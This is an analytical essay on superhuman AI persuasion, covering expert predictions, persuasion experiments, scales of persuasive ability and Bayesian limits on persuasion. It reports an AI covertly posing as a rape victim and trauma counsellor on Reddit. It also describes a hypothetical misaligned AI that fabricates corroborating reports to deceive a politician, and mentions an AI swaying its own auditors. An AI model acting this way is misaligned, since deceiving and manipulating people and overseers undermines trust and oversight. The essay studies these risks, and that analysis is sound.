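# Superhuman persuasion: whether the idea is coherent and whether persuasion has an upper bound

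## The claim that AI will out-persuade people, and the terms needed to assess it

Superhuman persuasion is the ability to persuade people better than the best human persuaders. Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. It includes truthful argument, where the persuader offers true claims and sound reasons that the listener can inspect and reject. It also includes manipulation, where the persuader deceives the listener or exploits flaws in the listener's reasoning. Some prominent AI developers expect machines to become superhuman persuaders, perhaps quite early. Sceptics reply that words have a limited effect on people, whether a human or a machine chooses them.

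Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known version of the prediction on 25 October 2023, when he wrote on X that he expected AI "to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023) reported the post as a warning, though Altman did not say what the outcomes would be.

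Elon Musk made a similar prediction on 19 October 2026, writing that many people, possibly including himself, were going to get "one-shotted" by "super persuasive super intelligences". In video games, to one-shot an enemy is to defeat it with a single blow. Musk neither defined the word nor gave an example, according to EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026). He presumably meant that one exchange would be enough to overturn a person's judgement. Unlike Altman's prediction, Musk's is about persuaders that are already superintelligent, so it has no bearing on whether superhuman persuasion will arrive before superintelligence.

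Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that words have this kind of power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that no "conceivable arrangement of words in the universe" could make him kill himself in the next ten seconds, even if the persuader had infinite intelligence. (Elsewhere he has set the limit at ten words.) He described a graph of the time a persuader would need to talk him into suicide against the persuader's intelligence. In his view, the time may fall as intelligence rises, but it would not fall to ten seconds even as intelligence goes to infinity, and perhaps no amount of time would be enough.

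Caplan's evidence is his knowledge of himself, which someone who believes AI could be irresistible might call unreliable. But it is hard to think he is wrong about a request this extreme, made in so little time. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier is also doubtful, and explains in a segment of the 80,000 Hours episode *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* why even a superhuman general AI "won't be that persuasive".

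### What the two sides disagree about

Altman and Caplan could both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose a persuader wants a particular thing from an audience. Let H be the share of the audience that the best human persuader could win over, A the share that the best AI could, and C the share that the best possible persuader could. Altman predicts that A will exceed H. Caplan claims that C is tiny when the persuader has ten seconds to talk people into suicide.

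The disagreement is about the gap between the best human persuaders (H) and the upper limit of persuasion (C) on more ordinary tasks, such as winning a vote or a donation, or getting someone to reveal a password. If the gap is small, an AI could still beat the best humans, but only slightly. A large gap would leave room for an AI to be far more persuasive than anyone has been so far.

Three questions are mixed up in all this, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

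"More persuasive than any human" has no clear meaning until someone specifies the task, the audience, the channel and the time allowed. Persuasion has no single scale like the one in chess, where players win, lose or draw under the same rules. Someone who is brilliant at selling cars may be hopeless at getting a teenager to revise for an exam.

An upper bound, or ceiling, is the most that any persuader, however intelligent, could achieve under stated conditions. The conditions matter a great deal. Caplan's were about as unfavourable to the persuader as possible. Altman has since described a worry at the other extreme. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he imagined the whole world talking to one AI model, which keeps learning from those conversations and "subtly convinces you of something" without anyone having intended it.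 The show's host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that in his experience as a professor people are "pretty hard to persuade". But a low ceiling on what one conversation can achieve would not rule out Altman's scenario, which depends on a small push, in the same direction, on a very large number of people over a long time.

*Does persuasion arrive before other abilities?* Altman predicts in his post that it will, and "well before". He could be wrong even if the idea of superhuman persuasion is coherent and persuasion's upper bound is high, since persuasion might be one of the last things machines master. Defending his prediction requires a reason to expect persuasion early, based either on how companies train AI or on the nature of persuasion itself.

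The height of the ceiling on persuasion matters most for how much power an AI could gain through intelligence alone. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the classic worry that an AI that cannot yet do anything in the world by itself might talk people into doing things for it. If the ceiling is high, such a system needs little more than a way to communicate with the right person. If it is low, intelligence alone gives limited social power, and the system or whoever controls it would also need things such as money, allies, force, or control over what others get to see. A high ceiling is therefore a reason to restrict who may talk to the system, while under a low one it makes more sense to guard bank accounts and servers.

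Persuasive AI could also affect who wins contests between people. In experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The team, from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, points to elections, lobbying and fundraising, where the most persuasive side wins. It suggests that influence could flow to the campaigns and companies with the best access to such systems. If every side has access, influence could instead flow to the firms that build the systems and decide which positions a model will argue for. The team also raises the possibility that an AI with aims of its own might sway the people who audit it.

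None of these outcomes requires anything like hypnosis. For example, a shift of a couple of percentage points can decide a close election. But a persuader needs an audience, and Tadepalli argues that getting one is the main obstacle outside the laboratory, where people have not agreed in advance to listen.

### Belief as probability

To derive a ceiling, one needs a model of the person being persuaded. The standard model treats a belief as a probability. A listener does not simply accept or reject a claim but gives it, say, a 20% chance of being true. The probability before the persuader's message is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. (Economists, who have worked on these models most, call the persuader the sender and the listener the receiver.)

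Bayes' rule gives the step from prior to posterior. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of receiving this message if the claim is true, divided by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false. The formula follows from the more familiar version of the rule, P(claim | message) = P(message | claim) × P(claim) / P(message). Dividing this equation by the same equation for the claim's negation cancels P(message).

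Suppose a listener gives a 20% chance to the claim that bypasses reduce traffic in town centres. A persuader presents a count showing that traffic fell in a town that built a bypass. The listener thinks such a count would turn up 60% of the time if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, so odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, and the listener's probability rises from 20% to about 43%.

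Suppose instead that the persuader had counts from ten towns and chose which one to show. If the claim is true, at least one of the ten will almost certainly appear to support it. If the claim is false, the chance of that is still about 89%, treating the towns as independent. The likelihood ratio therefore drops to about 1.12. A listener who knows how the persuader picked the count should raise their confidence in the claim only from 20% to 22%, whereas the same count would justify a rise of 23 points if the persuader had not selected it.

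A Bayesian listener always revises probabilities exactly as Bayes' rule requires, allowing for how the persuader chose the message. Nobody does this perfectly. Some people barely change their estimates when they should change them a lot. Others take the hand-picked count at face value and go to 43% when the correct answer is 22%, and a dishonest persuader can exploit the error. A ceiling derived for Bayesian listeners is therefore a benchmark, and applying it to real people requires a further argument about how, and how far, they depart from the rule.

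### How experimenters measure persuasion

Most experiments measure people's attitudes rather than asking them for probabilities. An attitude is being for or against something, such as a council's plan to build a bypass, while a belief is about whether something is the case, such as whether the bypass would cut traffic. Someone can accept every claim about traffic and still oppose the bypass because it would go through woods. A persuader might change that person's attitude by making the woods seem less important, without changing any belief about traffic. A score of 60 out of 100 for agreement with a policy is therefore not a probability, and Bayes' rule does not directly limit how far it can move.

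The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show the usual procedure. In the first, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then assigned them at random to a text conversation, typically about fourteen minutes long, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. Afterwards they rated the same position again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

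The control group accounts for other things that can change ratings, such as people answering a little differently the second time or being in a good mood after a chat. The result is a percentage-point shift, the difference in average agreement between the people who faced a persuader and the control group. If agreement averages 62 after persuasive conversations and 50 after neutral ones, the shift is 12 points.

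An average shift of twelve points could mean that every listener moved by twelve points, or that about one in eight went from total opposition to total support while everyone else stayed put. Politically, those are very different outcomes. The scale also stops at 100, so someone who starts at 95 can rise by only five points, however good the persuader. This limit comes from the questionnaire, but it is easy to mistake for a limit on persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found a smaller gap between AI and human persuaders among people who already leaned towards the position, and they note that lack of room on the scale may be part of the reason.

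The measured effect also depends on when participants give the second rating. An AI effect of 12.9 points immediately after the conversation had shrunk to 1.9 points when the team followed up with participants five to ten months later.

Other researchers report a standardized effect size, usually written d. This is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, a 12-point shift is a d of 0.4. With bell-shaped scores, this puts the average person in the persuaded group above about 66% of the control group. By a rough convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

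Because d is measured in standard deviations, it lets one compare a study that used a seven-point scale with one that used a hundred-point scale. But it also depends on how much people differed to begin with. A 12-point shift is a d of 0.4 in a group with a standard deviation of 30 and 0.8 in a group with a standard deviation of 15, although the persuader moved both groups equally far. The value also depends on whether researchers divide by the spread of people's scores or by the spread of the changes in those scores, which is often narrower and so gives a larger d.

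Persuasion can also be measured by what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models tried to get them to sign real petitions with their own name and email address. In the second experiment, a conversation with the AI raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points, or about twenty extra signatures for every hundred people. Support for the petition, measured as an attitude, rose by 0.15 of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual convention.

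The researchers also checked whether the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most also collected the most signatures, and found no sign that they did. The correlation was 0.05 across fifteen combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few data points, they could have missed a moderate correlation. But other results in the same experiments are consistent with the idea that changing attitudes more doesn't mean collecting more signatures. Supplying information about the issue changed attitudes more than any other strategy but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the AI mix all the techniques. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had.

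## What superhuman persuasion would be

Anyone who calls an AI a superhuman persuader has to specify which means it may use, as well as the task, audience, channel and time. Hackenburg and colleagues first called their paper *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The later title adds "in text-based dialogue", which limits the claim to that channel and leaves open who would be more persuasive face to face.

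It also matters which humans the AI has to beat. According to AI News, OpenAI has counted a model as superhuman if its arguments rank in the 95th percentile or higher against replies that people wrote on Reddit. One human reply in twenty meets that standard, so the best human persuaders would far exceed it.

A model can meet a fixed standard for superhuman persuasion in one test and miss it in another if the tests permit different means. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes two tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o that used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. In OpenAI's own test, contractors rated the model's arguments at about the 78th percentile, below the company's threshold for "superhuman". Researchers in Zurich then had the model post on the forum covertly, where it posed as a rape victim and a trauma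 counsellor, among others. It seems to have changed minds at a rate that put it in the 98th percentile of users, which is above OpenAI's threshold. The Zurich test counted changed minds while OpenAI's used ratings, so the gap doesn't show how much the lying helped.

### Scales of persuasive ability

Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, sorts persuaders into four tiers: the median person, the median professional doing their own job, the best humans, and persuaders who are meaningfully better than the best humans in several important ways. Linch's examples of the best humans are Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai for diplomacy, Bill Clinton for talking politics in person, and Donald Trump for television and tweets. None of them would obviously beat another at that person's speciality. Linch defines persuasion very broadly, including deception, building relationships and founding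 religions, and on that definition places current AI between the median person and the median professional.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a policy for tracking catastrophic risks from its models, rated their persuasiveness on four levels. A "low" model was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and a "medium" one matched a typical newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a random person. A "high" model matched a "country-wide change agent". A "critical" model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest, which OpenAI described as a superhuman threat. The gap between the top two levels is so large that an AI could be far more persuasive than any human who has ever lived without reaching "critical". OpenAI has thus used "superhuman" both for beating 95% of Reddit replies and for something close to mind control. It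 has since dropped the scale, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves persuasion to measures outside the framework, such as limits on using OpenAI's tools for political campaigning and lobbying.

A post on an AI forum describes a longer scale, from subhuman persuasion up to complete control of behaviour, with arguments for and against each level.

At the lowest level, an AI persuades less well than a reasonably good salesperson or someone in the listener's own life. Today's systems have clearly reached this level. They might struggle to go further because people know they are talking to a machine. A mother can get her son to send flowers on Mother's Day partly because he knows she will be sad if he doesn't, but he can ignore a chatbot without hurting anyone. This is a good reason to expect AI to do badly at some tasks, though AI has still beaten champion debaters at changing political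 attitudes.

The next level is ordinary human persuasion, up to that of the best car salesman at the local dealership. People reach this level without devoting much of their lives to it, so a machine with expert-level training in everything probably could too. The main reason for doubt is that a lot of everyday persuasion depends on offering something in exchange, and intelligence alone doesn't give an AI anything to offer. An employer can offer money and status, and even a mediocre car salesman can offer a ride in a nice car.

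Some charismatic leaders have persuaded people to devote their lives to a cause they would never have chosen for themselves. So this is possible with some people in some places, and an AI that gave excellent advice or ran a company unusually well might win the same kind of loyalty. But perhaps such leaders owe more to their situation than to their skill. Rasputin's hold over the Russian imperial couple rested largely on their belief that he could heal their haemophiliac son. Steve Jobs was a famous salesman, but his persuasive skill had little effect outside computers and phones. Famous politicians tend to rise once or twice, in one country, which makes it hard to separate talent from luck. To do so, we would have to put the same leader in many different societies and count the successes. Nobody can do that with a human, but it would be possible with copies of an AI.

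The ladder has two kinds of "hypnotic" persuasion above the charismatic leader. In the first, the AI is a charismatic leader for everybody. It is no better with any individual than the best humans, but it talks to a great many people at once and tailors its approach to each. Religious texts and manifestos have moved millions without any tailoring, so tailored versions might do more. But advertisers and political movements already divide their audiences into groups, and if a hundred or so types of listener capture most of the differences that matter, tailoring to the individual will add little.

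The other kind is hypnotic in the ordinary sense: the AI gets people to do things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible. This might be possible because people sometimes act out of character without knowing why, and an AI with enough data might find patterns in when this happens. But human hypnosis seems to need a willing and suggestible subject, and doing the same to unwilling people may be far harder, just as selling a car to someone who wants one is fairly easy but selling one to someone who doesn't is close to impossible.

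The most extreme form of superhuman persuasion would be arbitrary control, where one strange noise makes a listener's arm move an inch to the left and another makes the listener pick up an axe. Presumably a particular brain state precedes each action a body can perform, so a signal that produced that state would produce the action. But the brain may be too chaotic to steer this way or too complex to simulate, and a persuader may never learn enough about a particular brain to know what signal to send.

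According to the post, anything more persuasive than a leader who is charismatic to everybody would be surprising. Doubting beyond that point seems reasonable, though the evidence for such a limit is mostly a lack of examples that exceed it.

Caplan's example, ten words that would make him kill himself, belongs at or near the top of this ladder. Someone could agree with him completely and still expect AI to become more persuasive than the best human leaders. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Three AI Pills*, complains that people confuse the claim that an ability has some upper bound with the claim that humans are already near it. Scott Alexander (2025), in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, similarly worries that people will equate superhuman persuasion with godlike hypnosis and then dismiss it, when it might only mean being somewhat more persuasive than Steve Jobs.

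### Which means count

One forum writer was convinced for a year and a half that superhuman persuasion made no sense unless it meant hypnosis and drugs. The writer had been picturing normal talk that magically produces agreement, and changed their mind when a friend pointed out that blackmail, bribery and deception also count. This broadened the writer's definition of persuasion without adding any new evidence about AI or people.

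Bribery shows why the list matters. In one informal experiment, the organiser of a play-money prediction market promised to try very hard to settle it as "no" and invited the traders to talk them into "yes". The organiser held out for most of a month, then gave in after a lot of pleading and pledges of about $4,000 to charity. The organiser later wondered whether, if someone gave an AI $10,000 to do the same thing, its success would be due to the AI or the money.

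A sensible way to answer is to compare the AI with a human persuader who has the same $10,000. If the AI gets more for the money, perhaps because it works out which charity this person cares about, the difference comes from its skill. Mowshowitz also makes this comparison, asking whether an AI would do considerably better than any human with similar tools. Bribery then counts as persuasion in the broad sense, since the persuader has to communicate the offer, but a large budget does not make anyone a superhuman persuader.

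Blackmail works similarly, except that the persuader needs a secret instead of money. An AI that can search someone's whole online history may be much better than a human at finding one. What it can then make the victim do depends on how bad the secret is and whether the victim believes the threat. If threats of violence are allowed as well, the idea of a ceiling becomes rather uninteresting, since people give a mugger their wallets because of his knife rather than his words.

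Useful advice is a harder case. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* imagines a politician who ignored an AI's warning about problems with an infrastructure bill, after which the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI falsely reports that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining the politician. Over the next month, a think-tank report and many emails from constituents seem to confirm this, but the AI was involved in all of them. The politician believes the story, mostly because the AI has been right so often before.

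One critic of the post objected that this is deference to a competent adviser and has little to do with skill at persuasion. It still counts as persuasion on the broad definition, because the AI changed a belief by communicating. But the critic is right that the power comes from trust in the adviser, since a stranger making the same accusation in the same words would not be believed. Trust also has limits, and according to the post, such an AI could probably convince most people of slightly crazy things, but not that 1 + 1 = 3.

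Controlling a news feed counts too, if the persuader chooses what the listener sees in order to change their mind. In the earlier example, a listener who knew that the persuader had picked one traffic count out of ten had good reason to discount it. A persuader who controls the feed can remove this usual protection by hiding the other nine counts and anyone who would have mentioned them. The fair comparison is with a human editor who has the same control.

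Hypnosis, if it works at all, operates through words and so counts. Drugs do not, because they change the brain without communicating anything.

### Arguments for room above the best humans

The composite persuader is an imagined AI that uses, for each listener, whichever human approach works on that listener. The argument has three premises:

1. Most people are susceptible to somebody, whether a preacher, a salesman or a favourite writer.
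2. No human persuader has mastered all of these approaches.
3. An AI could learn them all and tell which one suits the person it is talking to.

If all three are true, the AI would persuade more people than any one human could, using only techniques that humans already use.

How many more people the composite convinces depends on whether different persuaders win over different people. Suppose there are ten persuaders, each able to convince 10% of an audience. If they all convince the same 10%, the composite also convinces 10%. If their successes are independent, it convinces about 65%, and if they never overlap, it convinces everyone. These figures assume that the AI picks the right approach first time, since a failed sales pitch may put people on their guard against the sermon that would have worked. Some approaches may also not transfer to an AI. A preacher's words, for example, might work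 because they come from a preacher who shares the audience's faith. Mowshowitz answers part of this by suggesting that the AI could tell a human what to say through an earpiece.

Alexander has a different argument, based on the distribution of talent. He compares Clinton to the sprinter Usain Bolt because both are at the far end of a bell curve. If nothing could move faster than 15 miles an hour, many athletes would reach that speed and nobody would stand out. Bolt does stand out, so the limit must be well above his speed. Clinton stands out for charisma in the same way, so it would be a strange coincidence if he were at the limit of what is possible.

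This is a good argument against assuming that the best human is the best possible persuader. It is weaker evidence that a persuader could be much better than the best human. Alexander does not measure charisma, and seeming more charismatic is not the same as changing more minds. Unlike Bolt's speed, which depends mostly on Bolt, a persuader's results also depend on the listener. Charisma could keep rising while the number of converts levels off, because the remaining people won't listen to anyone.

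Some people instead argue that nobody's preferences are fully consistent, so a persuader who understands a person's preferences better than the person does can exploit the inconsistencies. For example, someone might prefer job A to job B for the pay, B to C for the commute, and C to A for the colleagues. A persuader who notices this can lead them from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, charging a small fee for each move. The person welcomes every move, but ends up back in job A having paid three fees.

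The first part is surely true. But most people would notice what was happening after a round or two, and could then settle on a job. A persuader can also use inconsistent preferences only to move someone through choices that person already prefers, so inconsistent preferences about jobs couldn't be used to get someone to kill their grandmother.

The argument from numbers depends least on how persuasive an AI is in any one conversation. An AI that is slightly more persuasive than the best humans, talks to millions of people and always pushes in the same direction could have a very large total effect. Suppose it permanently wins over one listener in a hundred. To gain 100,000 supporters, it must talk to ten million people. A human canvasser having thirty conversations a day would need about 900 years to do that. The AI would have this advantage even if it were no more persuasive than the canvasser.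 AI could therefore surpass humans at changing opinion across a whole country before it surpasses them in individual conversations.

Competition or a lack of listeners could stop superhuman persuasion. *Risks from AI persuasion* finds no clear examples of easy, scalable ways to influence people. In the prediction-market experiment, the "no" side pushed back harder as the "yes" side increased its efforts.

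### Narrow channels and adversarial inputs

The usual reply is that intelligence cannot make up for a lack of options. A chess program far better than any human would still lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces. An AI limited to 500 words is in a similar position, because however clever it is, it can only choose the words.

A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁴³ ten-word sequences, though most are gibberish. To argue that persuasion has an upper bound, one has to claim either that none of these sequences would work or that the persuader couldn't find one that would. The second claim is easier to defend. Two computers can show the same screen while one runs Windows and the other Linux, and an attack designed for one will usually fail on the other. Similarly, a persuader who sees only a few typed replies may not know enough about what is going on inside a listener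 to find the words that would work.

The weakness of the chess comparison is that a persuader's resources can grow unless someone limits them. The persuader can learn more about the listener from a longer conversation, and would learn more from video than from text. It might also recruit a human to help.

People who believe arbitrary control is possible compare brains to neural networks. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly to make a network go wrong. With access to the network's internal numbers, an attacker can calculate how to change each pixel of a photograph so that the network labels a banana a crocodile, while people still see a banana. If brains have similar weaknesses, some harmless-looking string of words might trigger a particular action.

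The experiments so far are about vision. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) showed that images designed to fool neural networks can also mislead people who see them very briefly. The changes affected which of two wrong answers people chose, so they did more than make the pictures harder to recognise. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) found an effect even when participants could look for as long as they liked. They compared two nearly identical versions of a picture, and the alterations influenced which one they picked as more like, say, a cat. This bias in a forced choice is a much weaker effect than making someone see a cat that isn't there.

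Felix Wichmann and Robert Geirhos doubt that anything stronger is possible. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), they propose the "crocodile conjecture" that no small change to an arbitrary picture, such as one of bananas, will make a person see a crocodile, or whatever else the attacker has chosen. A few months later, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) reported something close to a counterexample in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. Using networks trained to resist adversarial inputs, they found small changes that strongly shifted what people saw towards a category chosen in advance. The two groups may mean different things by "small", since a change can be small when added up over all the pixels and still be easy to notice.

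Even so, such networks are an unreliable guide to human vision. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested them on images designed to expose disagreements between models, or between models and people. People mostly agreed with each other about what the images showed, but individual models mostly matched their answers no better than chance.

Applying these results to persuasion means assuming that language has weak points like those in vision, that a persuader could find them by practising on a model of the listener, and that exploiting one would cause an action rather than a mistake like misjudging a picture. The experiments test none of these assumptions. They make it more plausible that machines will discover small, unknown human biases, but give very little support to the idea that a sentence could make someone pick up an axe.

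### Four kinds of upper bound

People who say that persuasion has a limit may mean any of four things.

A *logical* bound holds because the task contradicts itself or the stated conditions, so no amount of intelligence or money can overcome it. For example, one persuader cannot convince a listener that a bypass will certainly be built while another convinces the same listener that it certainly won't.

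An *informational* bound comes from what the messages can tell the listener and what the persuader can find out about the listener. It would apply even if the listener reasoned perfectly. The single traffic count that a persuader picked from ten is weak evidence, however eloquently the persuader presents it. The limited-channel argument is also about this kind of bound.

*Psychological* bounds come from how human minds respond. A listener might be unwilling to do something whatever anyone says, even if the task involves no contradiction and the persuader has unlimited time and knows everything about the listener. Caplan suspects that nobody could persuade him to kill himself. Such bounds presumably vary between people, and for the same person between a good day and a terrible one.

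Practical bounds are the limits that access, time, money, rivals and the law impose. A persuader whose emails go unread has hit a practical bound, and we can't tell from its failure what would have happened if people had read them. Practical bounds are also the easiest to change. For example, in Altman's scenario the whole world talks to one model, so the model doesn't have to find an audience.

The ceiling in any particular case is the lowest of the four bounds, and people can disagree about it because they have different bounds in mind. Mowshowitz describes an exchange about whether a superpersuasive AI could get a high-speed railway built between San Francisco and Los Angeles within ten years for less than $50 billion, using existing construction technology. The policy analyst Dean Ball said no, because he did not think AI could realistically reform California's environmental law and then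 steer tens of billions of dollars cleanly through the state's government. Mowshowitz said yes, if the AI were persuasive enough, though it would end up taking over at least the California government. Ball treats the state's laws and institutions as a practical bound, while Mowshowitz thinks the AI could overcome that bound by persuading the people in those institutions.

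## How far evidence can move a rational listener

The informational bound is the easiest of the four kinds to calculate, because it assumes a listener who never reasons badly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict every defendant. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two errors equally bad, so she convicts whenever she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

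The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask the experts. The law requires him to report the results in full. The judge knows what these choices were and that he made them to get convictions.

If he investigates nothing, she acquits everyone, since 30% is below 50%. An investigation that always reveals the truth gets him convictions in 30% of cases. But he can do better with a less accurate one, which has two possible results and the following probabilities:

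| | Result "guilty" | Result "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant is guilty | 1 | 0 |
| Defendant is innocent | 3/7 | 4/7 |

Suppose 300 of 1,000 defendants are guilty. The result is "guilty" for all 300 and for three sevenths of the 700 innocent defendants, which is another 300. When the judge sees this result, she knows the defendant is one of 600 people, half of them guilty, so she convicts. In total, she convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

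The judge isn't making a mistake, though she appears to be. She decides 700 cases correctly (300 convictions and 400 acquittals), the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. The investigation leaves her no better or worse off, and only the prosecutor benefits.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models an AI that knows the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions and wants the user to guess "yes" as often as possible, while the user wants to guess correctly. If the questions are unrelated, a user who listens to the AI gets no more answers right, on average, than one who ignores it. If they are related, the AI's best strategy may help the user, but it can never raise the expected number of right answers by more than 50%. In one example with six questions, the user gains about 26%.

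### The ceiling and where it comes from

After the prosecutor's investigation, the judge's belief in guilt is 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is her prior. For any Bayesian listener, the average posterior, weighted by how likely each message is, equals the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition Bayes plausibility.

The proof starts by multiplying the probability of each message by the posterior it leads to, which gives the probability that the message arrives and the claim is true. Summing these products over all possible messages gives the probability that the claim is true, which is the prior. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, gives the intuition that a listener who expects to be more convinced after hearing the persuader should already be more convinced now.

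Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that for any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some investigation would produce that set. This averaging condition, Bayes plausibility, is therefore the only limit that the listener's rationality places on the persuader, and it determines the ceiling.

Suppose the listener's prior is p, and she acts only if her posterior reaches a threshold t, which is higher than p. Let a be the probability that she acts. Her posterior is at least t when she acts and at least zero when she doesn't, so her average posterior is at least a × t. But the average is p. Therefore a × t cannot exceed p, and

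probability of acting ≤ p/t

For the prosecutor, this is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. His 60% is the most that anyone could achieve with this judge.

The limit is lower if the claim is false. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, moving a listener from p to t takes a message with a likelihood ratio of at least [(1−p)/p] × [t/(1−t)]. Every message that makes her act must therefore be at least that many times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. Even if one of these messages is certain to arrive when the claim is true, the chance of getting one when it is false is at most 1 divided by that ratio:

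probability of acting if the claim is false ≤ [p/(1−p)] × [(1−t)/t]

For the prosecutor, this is (0.3/0.7) × (0.5/0.5) = 3/7, the share of innocent defendants who go to prison.

These limits get much tighter when the claim is unlikely and the stakes are high. Suppose an accountant receives an emailed request, apparently from the chief executive, to pay an invoice today. She thinks there is a 1% chance it is genuine, and that paying a thief would be nine times as bad as delaying a real payment. She should therefore pay only if she is at least 90% sure the request is genuine. With p = 0.01 and t = 0.9, any persuader has at most about a 1.1% chance of getting her to pay. If the request is fraudulent, the chance is at most about 0.11%.

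| Prior | Threshold | Most that any persuader can achieve | The same, if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 43% |
| 30% | 90% | 33% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 90% | 1.1% | 0.11% |

Neither formula includes anything about the persuader. Even an infinitely intelligent prosecutor would get 60%, because the limit depends only on what the judge believes beforehand and how sure she needs to be. Intelligence still matters below that limit, since a mediocre prosecutor might never think of the best investigation. A bribe or a threat could raise the limit above the figure in the table by changing what the listener stands to gain or lose, and so lowering t, but Kamenica and Gentzkow's model excludes bribes and threats.

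### The general method

The formula p/t covers a single decision with a single threshold. For more complicated cases, Kamenica and Gentzkow use a graph. Put the listener's belief, μ, along the bottom and the persuader's payoff when the listener holds that belief, v(μ), up the side. Then stretch a string tightly over the top of the graph. The height of the string above the listener's prior is the most that the persuader can get on average. The string is called the concave closure of v:

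V(μ) = sup{z : (μ, z) ∈ co(v)}

Here co(v) is the set of all weighted averages of points on the graph, and "sup" is the highest of these at μ. The method works because a persuader can produce such an average by sometimes sending a message that leads to one belief and sometimes one that leads to another.

The prosecutor's graph is a step, with a payoff of 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on. The string rises in a straight line from zero to the edge of the step, with a height of 2μ at belief μ, and then runs flat. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6. The sloped part of the string touches the graph at beliefs of 0 and 0.5, and those are the beliefs the prosecutor wants the judge to end up with. Making her 80% sure of one defendant's guilt, or leaving her slightly suspicious of someone she acquits, would waste evidence that could have helped to convict somebody else.

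If the graph is a straight line, the string lies along it and no message helps. So a persuader who wants the listener to be as confident as possible, and has no threshold to get her past, can't expect to gain anything if she is rational and shares its prior.

### What the ceiling does not limit

The ceiling does not stop a persuader from convincing people of the truth. The accountant's 1.1% is low because the email probably isn't genuine. If it is, and the chief executive can prove it, the accountant may go from 1% to near certainty in a minute. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) shows that if a claim is true, a Bayesian listener's expected posterior is never below her prior. A superhuman persuader that was also a superhuman scientist could change rational listeners' minds about many things on which it was right.

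The ceiling also applies to averages, so a single result can mislead badly. In Francetich and Kreps's example, Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded to show a five one time in five. Even if it is loaded, her first throw has an 80% chance of showing another number, which would lower her estimate to 9.6%. Similarly, a few fraudulent emails will look convincing by luck. A thief who emails a million accountants like the one above can expect at most about 1,100 payments.

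Talking for longer doesn't raise the ceiling, because a whole conversation counts as one long message. Stopping when the listener happens to be most convinced doesn't raise it either. To take the accountant from 1% to 90%, the evidence as a whole needs a likelihood ratio of 891. Ville's inequality, which *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) sets out, implies that if the claim is false, the chance of the ratio ever reaching 891 is at most 1 in 891, or 0.11% again, however long the conversation lasts. *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) quotes the statistician Richard Royall, who writes that the chances are good that an unscrupulous researcher who keeps looking for strong evidence against a true hypothesis will be "eternally frustrated".

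### If the persuader need not be honest

Unlike most persuaders, the prosecutor has to report whatever he finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to real cases that come close to this requirement. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals publish a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone.

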